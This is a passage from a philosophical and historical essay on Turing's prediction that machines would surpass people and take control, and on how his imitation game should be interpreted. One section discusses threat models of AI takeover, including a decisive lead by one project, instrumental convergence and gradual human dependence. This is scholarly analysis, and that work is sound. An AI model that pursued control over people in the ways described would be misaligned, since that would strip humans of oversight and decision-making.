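The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the objection in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) and answered Turing's point that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. He argued that he needed to beat only the machine he was claimed to be. If someone claims that Lucas's mind is a particular machine, Lucas finds the sentence G for that machine and sees that it is true. The machine cannot prove G, so he concludes that he is not that machine, and he can repeat the argument for any other machine his opponent proposes.

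The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical understanding is not computation, and that the brain must therefore use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He hoped that a future theory combining quantum mechanics and gravity would describe this process.

Most logicians and philosophers reject both arguments. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given the usual reason in 1960. The five steps establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To go beyond the machine and establish G itself, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. He may have good grounds for believing this about a short list of familiar axioms, but he is unlikely to have them for a programme as complicated as his whole mind, which he could not read through.

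It is also not obvious that human minds are consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic on axioms he took to be logical truths, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose thought that mathematicians can find and correct such errors, and he concluded in *Shadows of the Mind* that they do not use a procedure they could know to be sound. His critics can accept this conclusion, because mathematicians may still use a procedure that sometimes goes wrong, or a reliable one whose reliability they cannot establish, and evolution could easily have produced either.

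Even if Lucas were right, his argument would do little to weaken the prediction. He would have shown that each machine cannot prove certain specially constructed sentences, but a machine with that limit could still be a better engineer or strategist than a person. Penrose's claim would matter more, because he thought that understanding in general depends on a physical process that digital computers lack. It would still apply only to digital computers, since someone might build another kind of machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

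### From human level to far beyond it

Turing gave little reason to expect that machines would overtake people quickly. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion has since supplied a reason, but the philosopher David Thorstad thinks it is a weak one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a usable concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he denies that they will quickly become many times more intelligent than people by improving themselves. He was still arguing against the idea in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety (*Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*).

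Thorstad's general objection is that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence, and fast growth in the past is not enough. World population, for example, grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad uses shows it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

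He expects the growth of machine intelligence to slow as well, partly because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In the 1950s drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Clever machines would face the same shortage, since the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Bottlenecks would also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like, but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Some limits are physical, such as the size of atoms and the heat a chip can withstand.

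Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

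The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because the ratings are logarithmic. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether growth counts as explosive can depend on the units, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

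Thorstad's criticism of his opponents' positive arguments is harder to answer. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers build proportionately better designers, with the example of Turing himself, who was somewhat more gifted than the average person and helped to produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

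The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more explicit model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a machine's intelligence I improves is the design effort applied to it, divided by the "recalcitrance" of the problem, which is how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so progress gets easier as the machine improves. If people also supply a steady effort, equal at the start to the machine's own, then

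dI/dt = aI(1 + I),

where I starts at 1 and a is a constant. Choose a so that people working alone would double I every eighteen months. With the machine's help I doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Everything depends on falling recalcitrance, for which Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware. But between 1971 and 2014, as Thorstad points out, the research effort needed to keep the doublings going rose eighteenfold. The problem was getting harder, not easier.

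This is a strong case against an explosion, but Turing did not predict one. He said that machines would outstrip our feeble powers, which requires only that they pass us. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Nothing in his argument suggests that progress would stop at the human level, and it would be an odd coincidence if good ideas ran out exactly there.

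Growth that eventually stops can still have large effects. If bottlenecks held a machine to ten times the speed of a human researcher of the same ability, it would still do a year's work in about five weeks, and its owners could run as many copies as they could afford. Thorstad's argument counts against Turing's "not long", because slower progress means a longer wait, but it does little to weaken his prediction that machines would surpass people.

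### From intelligence to control

The intelligence explosion had also been a reason to expect machines to take control. In the version that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, one project improves so fast that it gains a decisive lead over everybody else, and its machine becomes the single decision-maker for the whole world. Two further claims explain why the machine might use this position badly: intelligence can go together with almost any goal, and agents with very different goals will often seek the same means, such as resources.

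If growth is slower, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to learn and react. The machines' powers would also be more ordinary, such as hacking, money and social influence, and someone would have to explain how these add up to control. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet done this in enough detail. However, he is asking whether machines could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do either. Turing's claim requires less, because machines could take control in his sense with everyone still alive and reasonably comfortable.

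Turing did not explain why his learning machine, or any more intelligent successor, would want to govern anyone. The machine only tries to earn pleasure and avoid pain at the hands of its teacher. Butler's story avoids this problem, because the machines need no ambitions if people hand things over to them for convenience. Slow progress is not much of a defence against this, since it gives people more time to become dependent as well as more time to notice what is happening.

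But people can decline to hand control to machines. Many countries let elected amateurs overrule experts who know far more, and voters have kept this arrangement because they care about who decides as well as how good the decisions are. They might take the same view of machines. Competition between companies or armies could make that hard to sustain, and perhaps it would, but this would be an argument about human institutions. It would not support Turing's "therefore", which presents machine control as a consequence of the machines' intelligence.

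### Irony, humour and propaganda

Two years before the prediction, people began to wonder how serious Turing was. In June 1949, after he told *The Times* that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* supposed that he "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, took him seriously enough to write to *The Times* and urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from him. According to Gonçalves, Trethowan brought up Butler's Erewhonians, who had guarded themselves against hostile machines. So when Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in 1951, a critic had already used it against him in print. Turing may have been teasing people like Trethowan by agreeing with them about what machines might do.

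The best-known testimony about Turing's tone is Robin Gandy's recollection that the 1950 *Mind* paper was propaganda and that Turing giggled over parts of it. Gandy was not describing the 1951 talks. He said Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the fact, as Gandy put it, that computers were capable of behaviour that people must count as intelligent. Turing believed this, though he admitted in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he defended publishing conjectures as long as they are clearly identified as conjectures. He may have exaggerated somewhat, since people who are campaigning tend to choose strong words, but Gandy's account gives no reason to think he was pretending.

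One joke in the paper comes close to the subject of the prediction. It concerns what Turing called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He wrote that this did not need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He was mocking the inference from "dreadful" to "impossible", which someone can do while still expecting the dreadful consequences.

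Gonçalves complains that Proudfoot reads the 1951 talks as gentle mockery without explaining whom Turing was mocking or why he would have welcomed a humiliating lesson for humanity. Gonçalves himself reads the irony as satire of intellectuals in powerful positions. In the 1947 lecture, Turing had divided the new computer's future staff into "masters", who plan its work, and "servants", who feed it cards, and he expected the machine to take over from both. He warned that the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He also imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with small children. Gonçalves concludes that Turing hoped such machines, taught by individuals and not by states or large corporations, would help spread power more evenly.

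This reading explains a good deal, including why Turing spent so much of the closing passage on intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs. It fits the rest of the passage less well. On the BBC he said that we should feel humbled "as a species", which includes servants as well as masters. And if machines take control, people lose power rather than sharing it more evenly. Gonçalves thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible, and does not claim that he was only joking.

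The Oxford University Press article treats the talks as satire on both the fearful and the hopeful, but its use of Turing's words is hard to reconcile with that reading. It concluded in January 2018 that the time to plan for either outcome was far off, if it ever came, citing Turing's word "remote" and his 1952 estimate that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass his test. But "remote" comes from the passage about pigs and rats, which the article presents as mockery. If Turing was serious about the date in that passage, he was probably also serious about the danger.

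The wording of *Can Digital Computers Think?* favours a serious reading, although Turing introduced the passage as an account of "irrational arguments", the reasons why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He could have been describing other people's anxiety without sharing it, and saying that a danger "can give us anxiety" does not mean that it should. But he also treated the danger from machines as different from the danger from pigs and rats, saying that the former would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, if it came at all. He would have had no reason to draw this distinction if he had thought both worries equally silly.

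Denis Williams, a friend from King's College, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". That seems roughly true of the 1951 prediction. Turing believed his conjecture and enjoyed being provocative about it, but he hadn't worked it out in much detail.

### If machines did surpass people

If machines came to do most intellectual work better than people, Lovelace's objection would become a dispute about who deserves credit for the machines' work, which would have no bearing on what the machines can do. Gödel's theorem would still hold, and Lucas could still construct his sentences, but hardly anyone would have a practical reason to care. Penrose's position would be harder to defend, because he tied ordinary mathematical understanding to a process that computers lack. He would have to say that machines were producing excellent mathematics without understanding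 any of it.

Thorstad's argument would be unaffected, since machines could be better than people at most things and still never become a thousand times better. It would also remain unclear how seriously Turing spoke, but that is a biographical question, since a forecast can come true even if its author was half joking.

The doubt about control would also remain, and it would matter much more than it does while the machines are hypothetical. Tests of ability could not settle it, so one would have to look at which decisions people had handed to machines, whether they could take those decisions back, and what they would lose by trying.

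## What Turing meant the test to establish

Turing wrote in *Mind* that the imitation game gave him a "criterion for 'thinking'", but he never said what kind of criterion he meant. A machine that won might count as thinking by definition, or its win might only be good evidence that it thinks. Philosophers and historians have proposed at least five readings, all of which have some support in his texts. Interpreters can also base their readings on different games, because Turing described a different one in 1948, 1950, 1951 and 1952.

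### A definition of thinking

An operational definition explains a word by a procedure, as when the heavier of two things is defined as the one that pulls down its side of a balance. In 1956 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", credited Turing with an operational definition of thinking, under which a machine can think if it answers questions well enough to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They called this definition behaviouristic, since it depends only on what the machine does. Copeland quotes the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French, who later said much the same.

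Turing gave some encouragement to those who read the test as an operational definition of intelligence. He called his original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and said that his questions about the game replace it. Replacing a vague question with a measurable one looks very much like giving an operational definition.

But Turing introduced the substitute with the words "Instead of attempting such a definition". When the radio discussion of 1952 opened with a request for a "mechanical definition" of thinking, he said that he did not want to give one, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that are worth discussing from those that are not, such as having the consistency of cold porridge. He suggested calling the machines that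 passed his test "Grade A" machines, to avoid begging the question of whether they think. He said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but that it was near enough for the discussion.

### A sufficient condition

Copeland reads Turing as offering a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking. Similarly, breathing without help shows that someone is alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Copeland relies on Turing's admission in *Mind* that a machine might think in a way very different from a man's. Such a machine could think and still lose the imitation game, so "thinking" cannot simply mean winning it.

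This argument rules out a definition on which only winners think, but Turing could still have held that winning logically guarantees thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people sometimes use the name "Turing Test" for this kind of claim, that certain behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind. The 1952 discussion suggests that Turing believed something weaker. If he had believed that winning guaranteed thinking, he would have had no need to call the winners "Grade A" and leave open whether they think.

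The strength of Turing's claim determines what could refute it. Copeland explains this with the word "bachelor". If it means an unmarried man of marriageable age, every such man is a bachelor in any world we can imagine, including one where men live for a thousand years. Likewise, if "thinks" meant "does well in the imitation game", we could not even imagine something that did well without thinking. A critic could refute that definition by describing a single exception, as Shannon and McCarthy did with a machine that looks up a stored reply to anything anyone could say to it. Nobody could build this machine, but it still counts as an exception because a definition has to hold in every case we can imagine.

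Copeland answers that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the game think. An impossible machine is therefore not a counterexample.

Copeland relies mostly on finding nothing in Turing's texts that claims more. He also cites Turing's remark to Newman in 1952 that the real technical difficulty lay in the time factor, which suggests that Turing cared about what a machine could do in a reasonable time. But Newman had just been talking about chess, and the wording of the *Mind* paper gives Copeland less support. Turing asked there whether any *imaginable* digital computer would do well, given adequate storage and speed. If storage is unlimited, a big enough table of replies would do well, so the answer is trivially yes. Turing probably had realistic sizes in mind, since he expected about a thousand million binary digits of storage to be enough for a good performance,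 but he did not include a limit in the question.

### Inductive evidence

The philosopher James Moor proposed a more modest reading in a 1976 article, "An Analysis of the Turing Test". He rejected the operational definition and treated the game as a good way to collect inductive evidence of thinking. We infer that other people think from what they say and do, but we don't define thinking as that behavior. If a machine did well in the game, we could make the same inference about it, though we might have to withdraw the inference later, for instance if engineers opened the machine and found something like a recording.

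Moor's claim is therefore harder to refute than Copeland's. One real machine that won without thinking would show that winning is not sufficient for thinking in the actual world. Moor could accept such a machine as a case of misleading evidence, provided it was unusual.

Turing did not explicitly present the game as inductive evidence, and Moor was arguing as much about what the test is good for as about what Turing had in mind. The best support for the inductive reading in Turing's *Mind* paper is his comparison with the *viva voce*, an oral examination. Turing pointed out that examiners already use the game, without player B, to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners treat a pass as evidence of understanding rather than its definition, and they know that a few students pass without understanding the subject.

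### The observer's part

In the last section of his 1948 report, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may judge the same object differently because one of them has found out the rules of its behaviour.

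The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes this as the key to the game. She compares intelligence with colour. On one common view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in ordinary light, so its colour depends partly on observers. In her version of Turing's criterion, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about anything in the game. Like Copeland, she treats this as a sufficient condition only. The restriction to the actual world excludes the machine with the stored replies.

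Her reading makes sense of some puzzling features of the game. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about how often the *interrogator* decides wrongly. If he had only wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it a list of problems. He would have had no obvious reason to hide the machine, give it a human rival and ask it to deceive someone.

Other scholars take the 1948 passage as a warning. Peter Millican thinks Turing was describing a prejudice we should guard against, and Gonçalves objects that nobody could get far in building an intelligent machine with such a subjective concept. Proudfoot replies that a criterion which specifies the observers and the conditions does not make the verdict arbitrary. The word "regard" is a harder problem for her. Turing was writing about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent. Our training also affects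 whether we regard a salesman as honest, but not whether he is honest. The passage is compatible with Proudfoot's theory but does not state it.

In 1952 Turing said that the jury in his test "should not be expert about machines". This fits Proudfoot's view, because someone who knows how the machine works is not a normal observer. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) instead proposes that Turing expected experts to explain away any intelligence they saw in a machine, and that he also wanted to mark the moment when ordinary people changed their minds. A more practical reason may be that experts would know which questions are difficult for a machine.

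*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that the test is statistical and equates intelligent behaviour with normal, or average, human behaviour. Exceptional abilities would then not help a machine pass, and one gullible interrogator would not decide the result, which would depend only on the pattern across many verdicts.

### A thought experiment

Gonçalves doubts that Turing was proposing a practical test, a view he reached in his doctoral thesis, *As máquinas vão pensar* (2020), and has defended since. *The Turing Test is a Thought Experiment* (2022) describes what he calls the Turing Test Dilemma. People who have studied the test as a controlled experiment have found it underspecified and poorly designed, which is hard to reconcile with the standard of Turing's other work. The difficulty goes away if the game was a thought experiment, because thought experiments such as Schrödinger's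 cat do not need practical details. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) uses the same comparison to point out that people in AI have several times tried to carry out Turing's experiment.

Gonçalves finds four pairings of players in the *Mind* paper: a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with a man, and one machine with another. Turing used the last pairing to illustrate universality, since the interrogator cannot tell a digital computer from the machine it is mimicking. Gonçalves thinks Turing varied the players deliberately, to show how far imitation by digital computers could go. Changing the players like this would ruin a laboratory study, but the physicist Ernst Mach called variation the basic method of thought experiments.

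Gonçalves also argues that Turing had the players converse to meet his opponents' terms. Until 1949 Turing was content with chess as a testing ground for machine intelligence. Between June and December of that year, Jefferson and Michael Polanyi raised objections, and Turing's critics dismissed chess as unimpressive because it follows fixed rules and wanted mastery of human language instead. The philosopher Karl Popper later recommended accepting an opponent's terms in imaginary experiments used in an argument.

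All this is good evidence that Turing designed the game with particular critics in mind, but weaker evidence that he did not want anyone to play it. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes "doing the experiment" to mean building a learning machine that can answer any question as a person would. That reading may be right, but Turing was still adding rules about juries in 1952, which suggests that he meant the game to be played.

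Gonçalves goes further and says that we have never seen a practical Turing test, because a valid player must learn from experience and cannot have any special preparation for the game. He cites Turing's warning about rigging a learning machine's lessons, but Turing gave it in the Heretical Theory talk, where he did not mention the game. In *Mind*, Turing was more relaxed about preparation and wrote that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator.

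Gonçalves mainly explains why Turing put the game in his paper. Someone can accept his explanation and still agree with Copeland, Moor or Proudfoot about what to conclude if a machine won.

### The chess game, the typed examination and the jury

Turing's first version of the game, in the 1948 report, used a paper machine, a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. The game has three participants: A and C, who are rather poor chess players, and B, who works the paper machine. B ought to be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can work it fairly fast. C sits in a separate room and plays chess against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between the rooms. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and that he had done an experiment of roughly this kind.

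*Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) connects the requirement that A and C be poor players with two other ideas in the report: that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and that a man comes close to being a machine when he concentrates and shuts out distractions. Psychologists have since found that weak players rely more on searching through possible moves, while strong players more often recognise familiar positions. Temtsin and Bartneck therefore think the game shows people behaving like machines as much as the reverse. A simpler explanation for the requirement is that the paper machine played only "a not very bad game of chess", so a strong player in A's place would have given himself away by playing too well.

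In 1950 Turing replaced chess with conversation and had the interrogator question two witnesses. In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in May 1951, he returned to a single witness. He imagined something like an oral examination, but with typed questions and answers so that the machine would not have to imitate a human voice. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering. He did not mention a woman or a pass mark.

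Turing gave more detailed rules in a 1952 discussion (Turing and Braithwaite). A jury must question a hidden witness "quite a number of times". Sometimes the witness is a man, which stops the jury from answering "machine" every time without proper thought. The machine may use tricks such as waiting before it replies or making spelling mistakes. To pass, it must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

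The chess game, the typed examination and the jury version are all two-party tests, so their verdicts mean something different from those of the three-party test of 1950. In the three-party test, the interrogator can compare a human's answers with a machine's, and the machine wins only if he finds it the more human of the two. A juror who judges one witness at a time can accept them all as human. A generous enough jury will pass every machine, so to interpret a pass, one also has to know how often the jury accepts real people.

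### Whether the machine must pass for a woman

The *Mind* paper begins with a game in which a man tries to pass for a woman, and a machine then takes his place. In two articles published in 2000, Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger took this literally to mean that the machine must also try to pass for a woman.

Sterrett argued that the paper contains two tests, which Turing presented as equivalent although they can give different results. She preferred the first, in which a man and a machine each pretend to be a woman. The man cannot rely on habit, because he has to notice which of his usual answers would give him away and think of better ones. The test therefore compares how resourceful the man and the machine are, rather than simply rewarding the machine for resembling a person.

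The two tests also give the interrogator different things to look for. If he thinks he is choosing between a man and a woman, he will probably ask about hair, clothes or childhood, and he may never try a question that would expose a machine. Turing did not say whether the interrogator is told about the substitution.

Copeland thinks it rather unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. Later in the paper Turing gives B's part to a man, and in the BBC talk of 1951 the question is whether a computer can imitate a brain. In 1952 he says that the machine has to "try and pretend to be a man". He also assumes in *Mind* that the machine's best strategy is to give answers "that would naturally be given by a man". In these passages "man" may mean a male or any human being, but it does not mean a woman specifically. Copeland is probably right about Turing's intentions, but Sterrett's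 test could still be the better one.

Scholars disagree about why Turing brought in a woman. Hodges calls the opening game a red herring. Gonçalves traces it to Jefferson, who had imagined putting a mechanical tortoise, a small robot built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, beside a real one. Jefferson expected the real tortoise to expose the mechanical one because he believed that the behaviour of males and females depends on their sex hormones. In Turing's game, the woman plays the part of the real tortoise, and the man, who lacks her physiology, tries to pass for her in conversation.

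### The score to match

Copeland reads the game between the man and the woman more simply, as the baseline for scoring the machine. The machine has to deceive the interrogator *as often* as the man does, so one has to run both games and compare the results.

Suppose that men and women play 100 games, and the men fool the interrogators in 40 of them. A machine then takes the men's place for another 100 games. It passes if it also fools the interrogators about 40 times, even though they tell the machine from the human being in the other 60 or so. Turing did not require 50, the number expected if the interrogators guessed at random. If the men had fooled the interrogators in only 20 games, the machine would have needed only about 20 to pass.

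Turing did not say how many games to play, and 100 with the men and 100 with the machine would be too few to settle a close result. If the men and the machine were equally good, and each fooled interrogators 40 per cent of the time on average, luck alone would produce a gap of 14 games or more about one time in twenty. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30 games, when the men did so in 40, might therefore be just as good.

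Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, adopted Copeland's rule when they ran both games with human players and a language model. They point out that Turing gave an explicit benchmark only for the three-party test. Their results gave no statistical reason to prefer the rule to the 50 per cent mark, but they recommend it because it is closer to what Turing wrote.

Turing predicted in *Mind* that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30 games out of 100 would fulfil this prediction. Some people have taken 30 as the pass mark, but Turing was predicting how well computers would play by then, and he did not say that this would be enough to pass. In the example, a machine that scored 30 would fool interrogators in ten fewer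 games than the men.

Copeland's rule follows Turing's wording closely, but it makes the standard for machines depend on how well men can pass for women. If men in some society know little about women's lives, interrogators will catch them easily, and the machine will have a lower standard to meet. Turing did not discuss this, and by 1952 he no longer mentioned the comparison with men imitating women.

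## The case that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence

The main argument for trusting the imitation game began as a reply to Jefferson, the Manchester neurosurgeon. He gave the Lister Oration to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949, and the *British Medical Journal* printed it that month as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. It must "not only write it but know that it had written it". He thought that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fuse, warm to flattery or be miserable about its mistakes.

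A machine could print the best sonnet in English and still not satisfy Jefferson, because nobody can inspect the feeling behind a sonnet. Asking the machine about its feelings would not help, because he thought it could easily signal a feeling it did not have. In a 1960 postscript, quoted by Garrison, Morton and Norman in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Jefferson called his oration "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He remembered Turing as a friend who believed passionately that computers had almost solved the problem of mind and brain.

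Turing and Jefferson argued in person at a Manchester seminar on 27 October 1949. According to the rough notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson accepted that the respiratory system is mechanical but not that the mind is. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied with the example of a sum on a blackboard. He might work towards the answer consciously or follow a routine, but his nerve cells operate unconsciously either way, and he wanted to keep the method separate from the mechanism. This is a weaker answer to Emmet than the one he gave the following year, because she could accept the distinction and say that a machine has only the mechanism.

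### The argument from other minds

In *Mind*, Turing argued that Jefferson's demand leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. If nothing a machine says or does can show that it thinks, then the only way to be sure is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. The same is true of other people, so by this standard Jefferson could know of no mind but his own. Turing allowed that solipsism might be the most logical view to hold, but said that it makes communication difficult and that people usually prefer "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and thought he would probably accept the game as a test instead.

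Turing admitted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he denied that anyone has to solve it before answering the question in his paper. Jefferson's objection was mostly about feeling, and conversation is much better evidence of intelligence than of feeling. Explaining a difficult line of verse takes intelligence by most people's standards, whether or not the poem moved the machine that explained it. But a machine could report grief over a fused valve without feeling any.

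Jefferson could also have replied that he relies on other people having bodies, brains and childhoods like his own, as well as on what they say. Turing did not discuss this reply. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, argued along similar lines in *Can machines think* (1952). He wrote that people would not attach the same significance to "I feel toothache" if a machine said it, and might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside. He added that, as Locke and Descartes had pointed out, people would hesitate to attribute conscious thought even to a parrot that argued like a man.

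Locke and Descartes give Mays little support. Locke thought that people who heard a parrot philosophise would call it "a very intelligent rational parrot", not a man. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could arrange its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can, so he treated flexible conversation as a sign of a mind. Jefferson had cited Descartes, and Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, a historical article that shares its title with Mays's, mentions evidence that Turing read and annotated those citations. Jefferson may therefore have helped suggest the test that Turing used against him.

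### The sonnet and Mr Pickwick

A gramophone record could say "I feel toothache", but it could not pass the oral examination that Turing imagined for Jefferson's sonnet-writing machine. The machine's sonnet opens with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would. The machine agrees, but objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Asked about Mr Pickwick, the hero of Dickens's first novel, the machine admits that he reminds it of Christmas in a way. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine doubts that the interrogator is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

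Answering these short questions takes several kinds of knowledge. The witness has to notice that "a spring day" would leave a ten-syllable line one syllable short. It has to know something about cold weather and compliments to see why a comparison to a winter's day would be unwelcome. The last question is the hardest because the interrogator has built a bad argument from the witness's own answers, and the witness has to find the step that fails.

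Turing thought that if a machine's answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance". He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, switched on from time to time.

Good answers to Turing's own questions would be little evidence of intelligence today. The dialogue has been in print since 1950, and large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce language by predicting very large amounts of text, were almost certainly trained on it. An examiner now has to invent new questions of the same kind.

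### The argument in steps

Turing's reply to Jefferson amounts to this:

1. People cannot observe each other's thoughts. They credit one another with thought because of how they behave, and above all how they converse.
2. Under searching questions, this machine converses as well as a person does.
3. Therefore people should credit the machine with thought too, unless they can give a further reason not to.

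A remark by Polanyi at the 1949 seminar casts doubt on the first step. He thought that accepting someone as a person implies accepting functions that nobody has specified. This suggests that people do not infer each other's minds from evidence at all, in which case there is no everyday inference to extend to machines. But teachers and employers do judge how well people think from what they say, and that is enough for an argument about intelligence, even if Polanyi was right about minds in general.

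The second step depends on the range and depth of the questions. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. If the witness could keep the conversation to the weather, good answers would show only that it could talk about the weather. Depth requires follow-up questions, as in the Pickwick dialogue, because a witness can sometimes give a good first answer by luck or from memory. Turing's rules allow searching questions but do not require them, so an interrogator who makes only small talk may pick the machine as the human without establishing the second step.

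Turing suspected that people doubted machines because of the ones they had already seen. Those machines were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared the doubters to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do something does not impress people who say it never will, because they find any mechanical method "really rather base". He thought their criticism was often a disguised form of Jefferson's objection.

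### Dennett's defence of the unrestricted test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in his 1984 essay "Can Machines Think?". He argued that nothing could win an unrestricted imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, which he called the quick-probe assumption. On this assumption, the test can be short because a machine is very unlikely to have the ability it samples without those other abilities.

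One of his examples of a question that needs knowledge of the world came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", where "they" means the group. If "advocated" changes to "feared", "they" means the committee, although the grammar is the same. To interpret the sentence correctly, a witness has to know something about demonstrations and what committees worry about.

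Dennett also imagined asking a witness to explain a joke. An Irishman gets two wishes from a genie and uses the first to ask for a pint of Guinness, which refills itself as he drinks. Delighted, he uses the second to ask for another one. The joke leaves unstated that one bottomless glass is as good as two, so the witness has to work this out.

Dennett knew that people can cheat on a quick probe. His example was a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports contest, and eat quenelles for lunch. Great Falls, Montana, could pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but Dennett could not imagine why the city would bother. That argument is less reassuring now than in 1984, because companies have spent enormous sums on machines that converse well.

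Language models can also interpret most sentences of Winograd's kind, which researchers once thought would be a good way to identify a machine. The models may have acquired the knowledge that the sentences require, or the sentences may test for it less well than they seemed to, because a model can learn from enough text which words tend to go together. Only an unrestricted test would let an interrogator investigate this by asking about other things that the same knowledge should cover, such as what the committee might do if the group promised to bring stewards.

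Gonçalves quotes Dennett's verdict that the test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". Gonçalves also reports Dennett's complaint, after his experience with the Loebner Prize chatbot contest, that the test "requires too much Disney and not enough science" and was too difficult for the real world. These are good reasons not to organise such contests, but they do not undermine his claim that the unrestricted game is a strong enough test of thinking.

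### Harnad's Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought typed conversation left out too much of what people can do. From 1989 he argued for a Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot. It must be able to talk and to do everything people do with objects and with each other, and people must be unable to tell its performance from a human's.

One of his reasons follows from Turing's own argument. People judge each other by their actions as well as their words, including how they handle a cup or react to a face. A test that relies on how we ordinarily recognise other minds should therefore include such actions.

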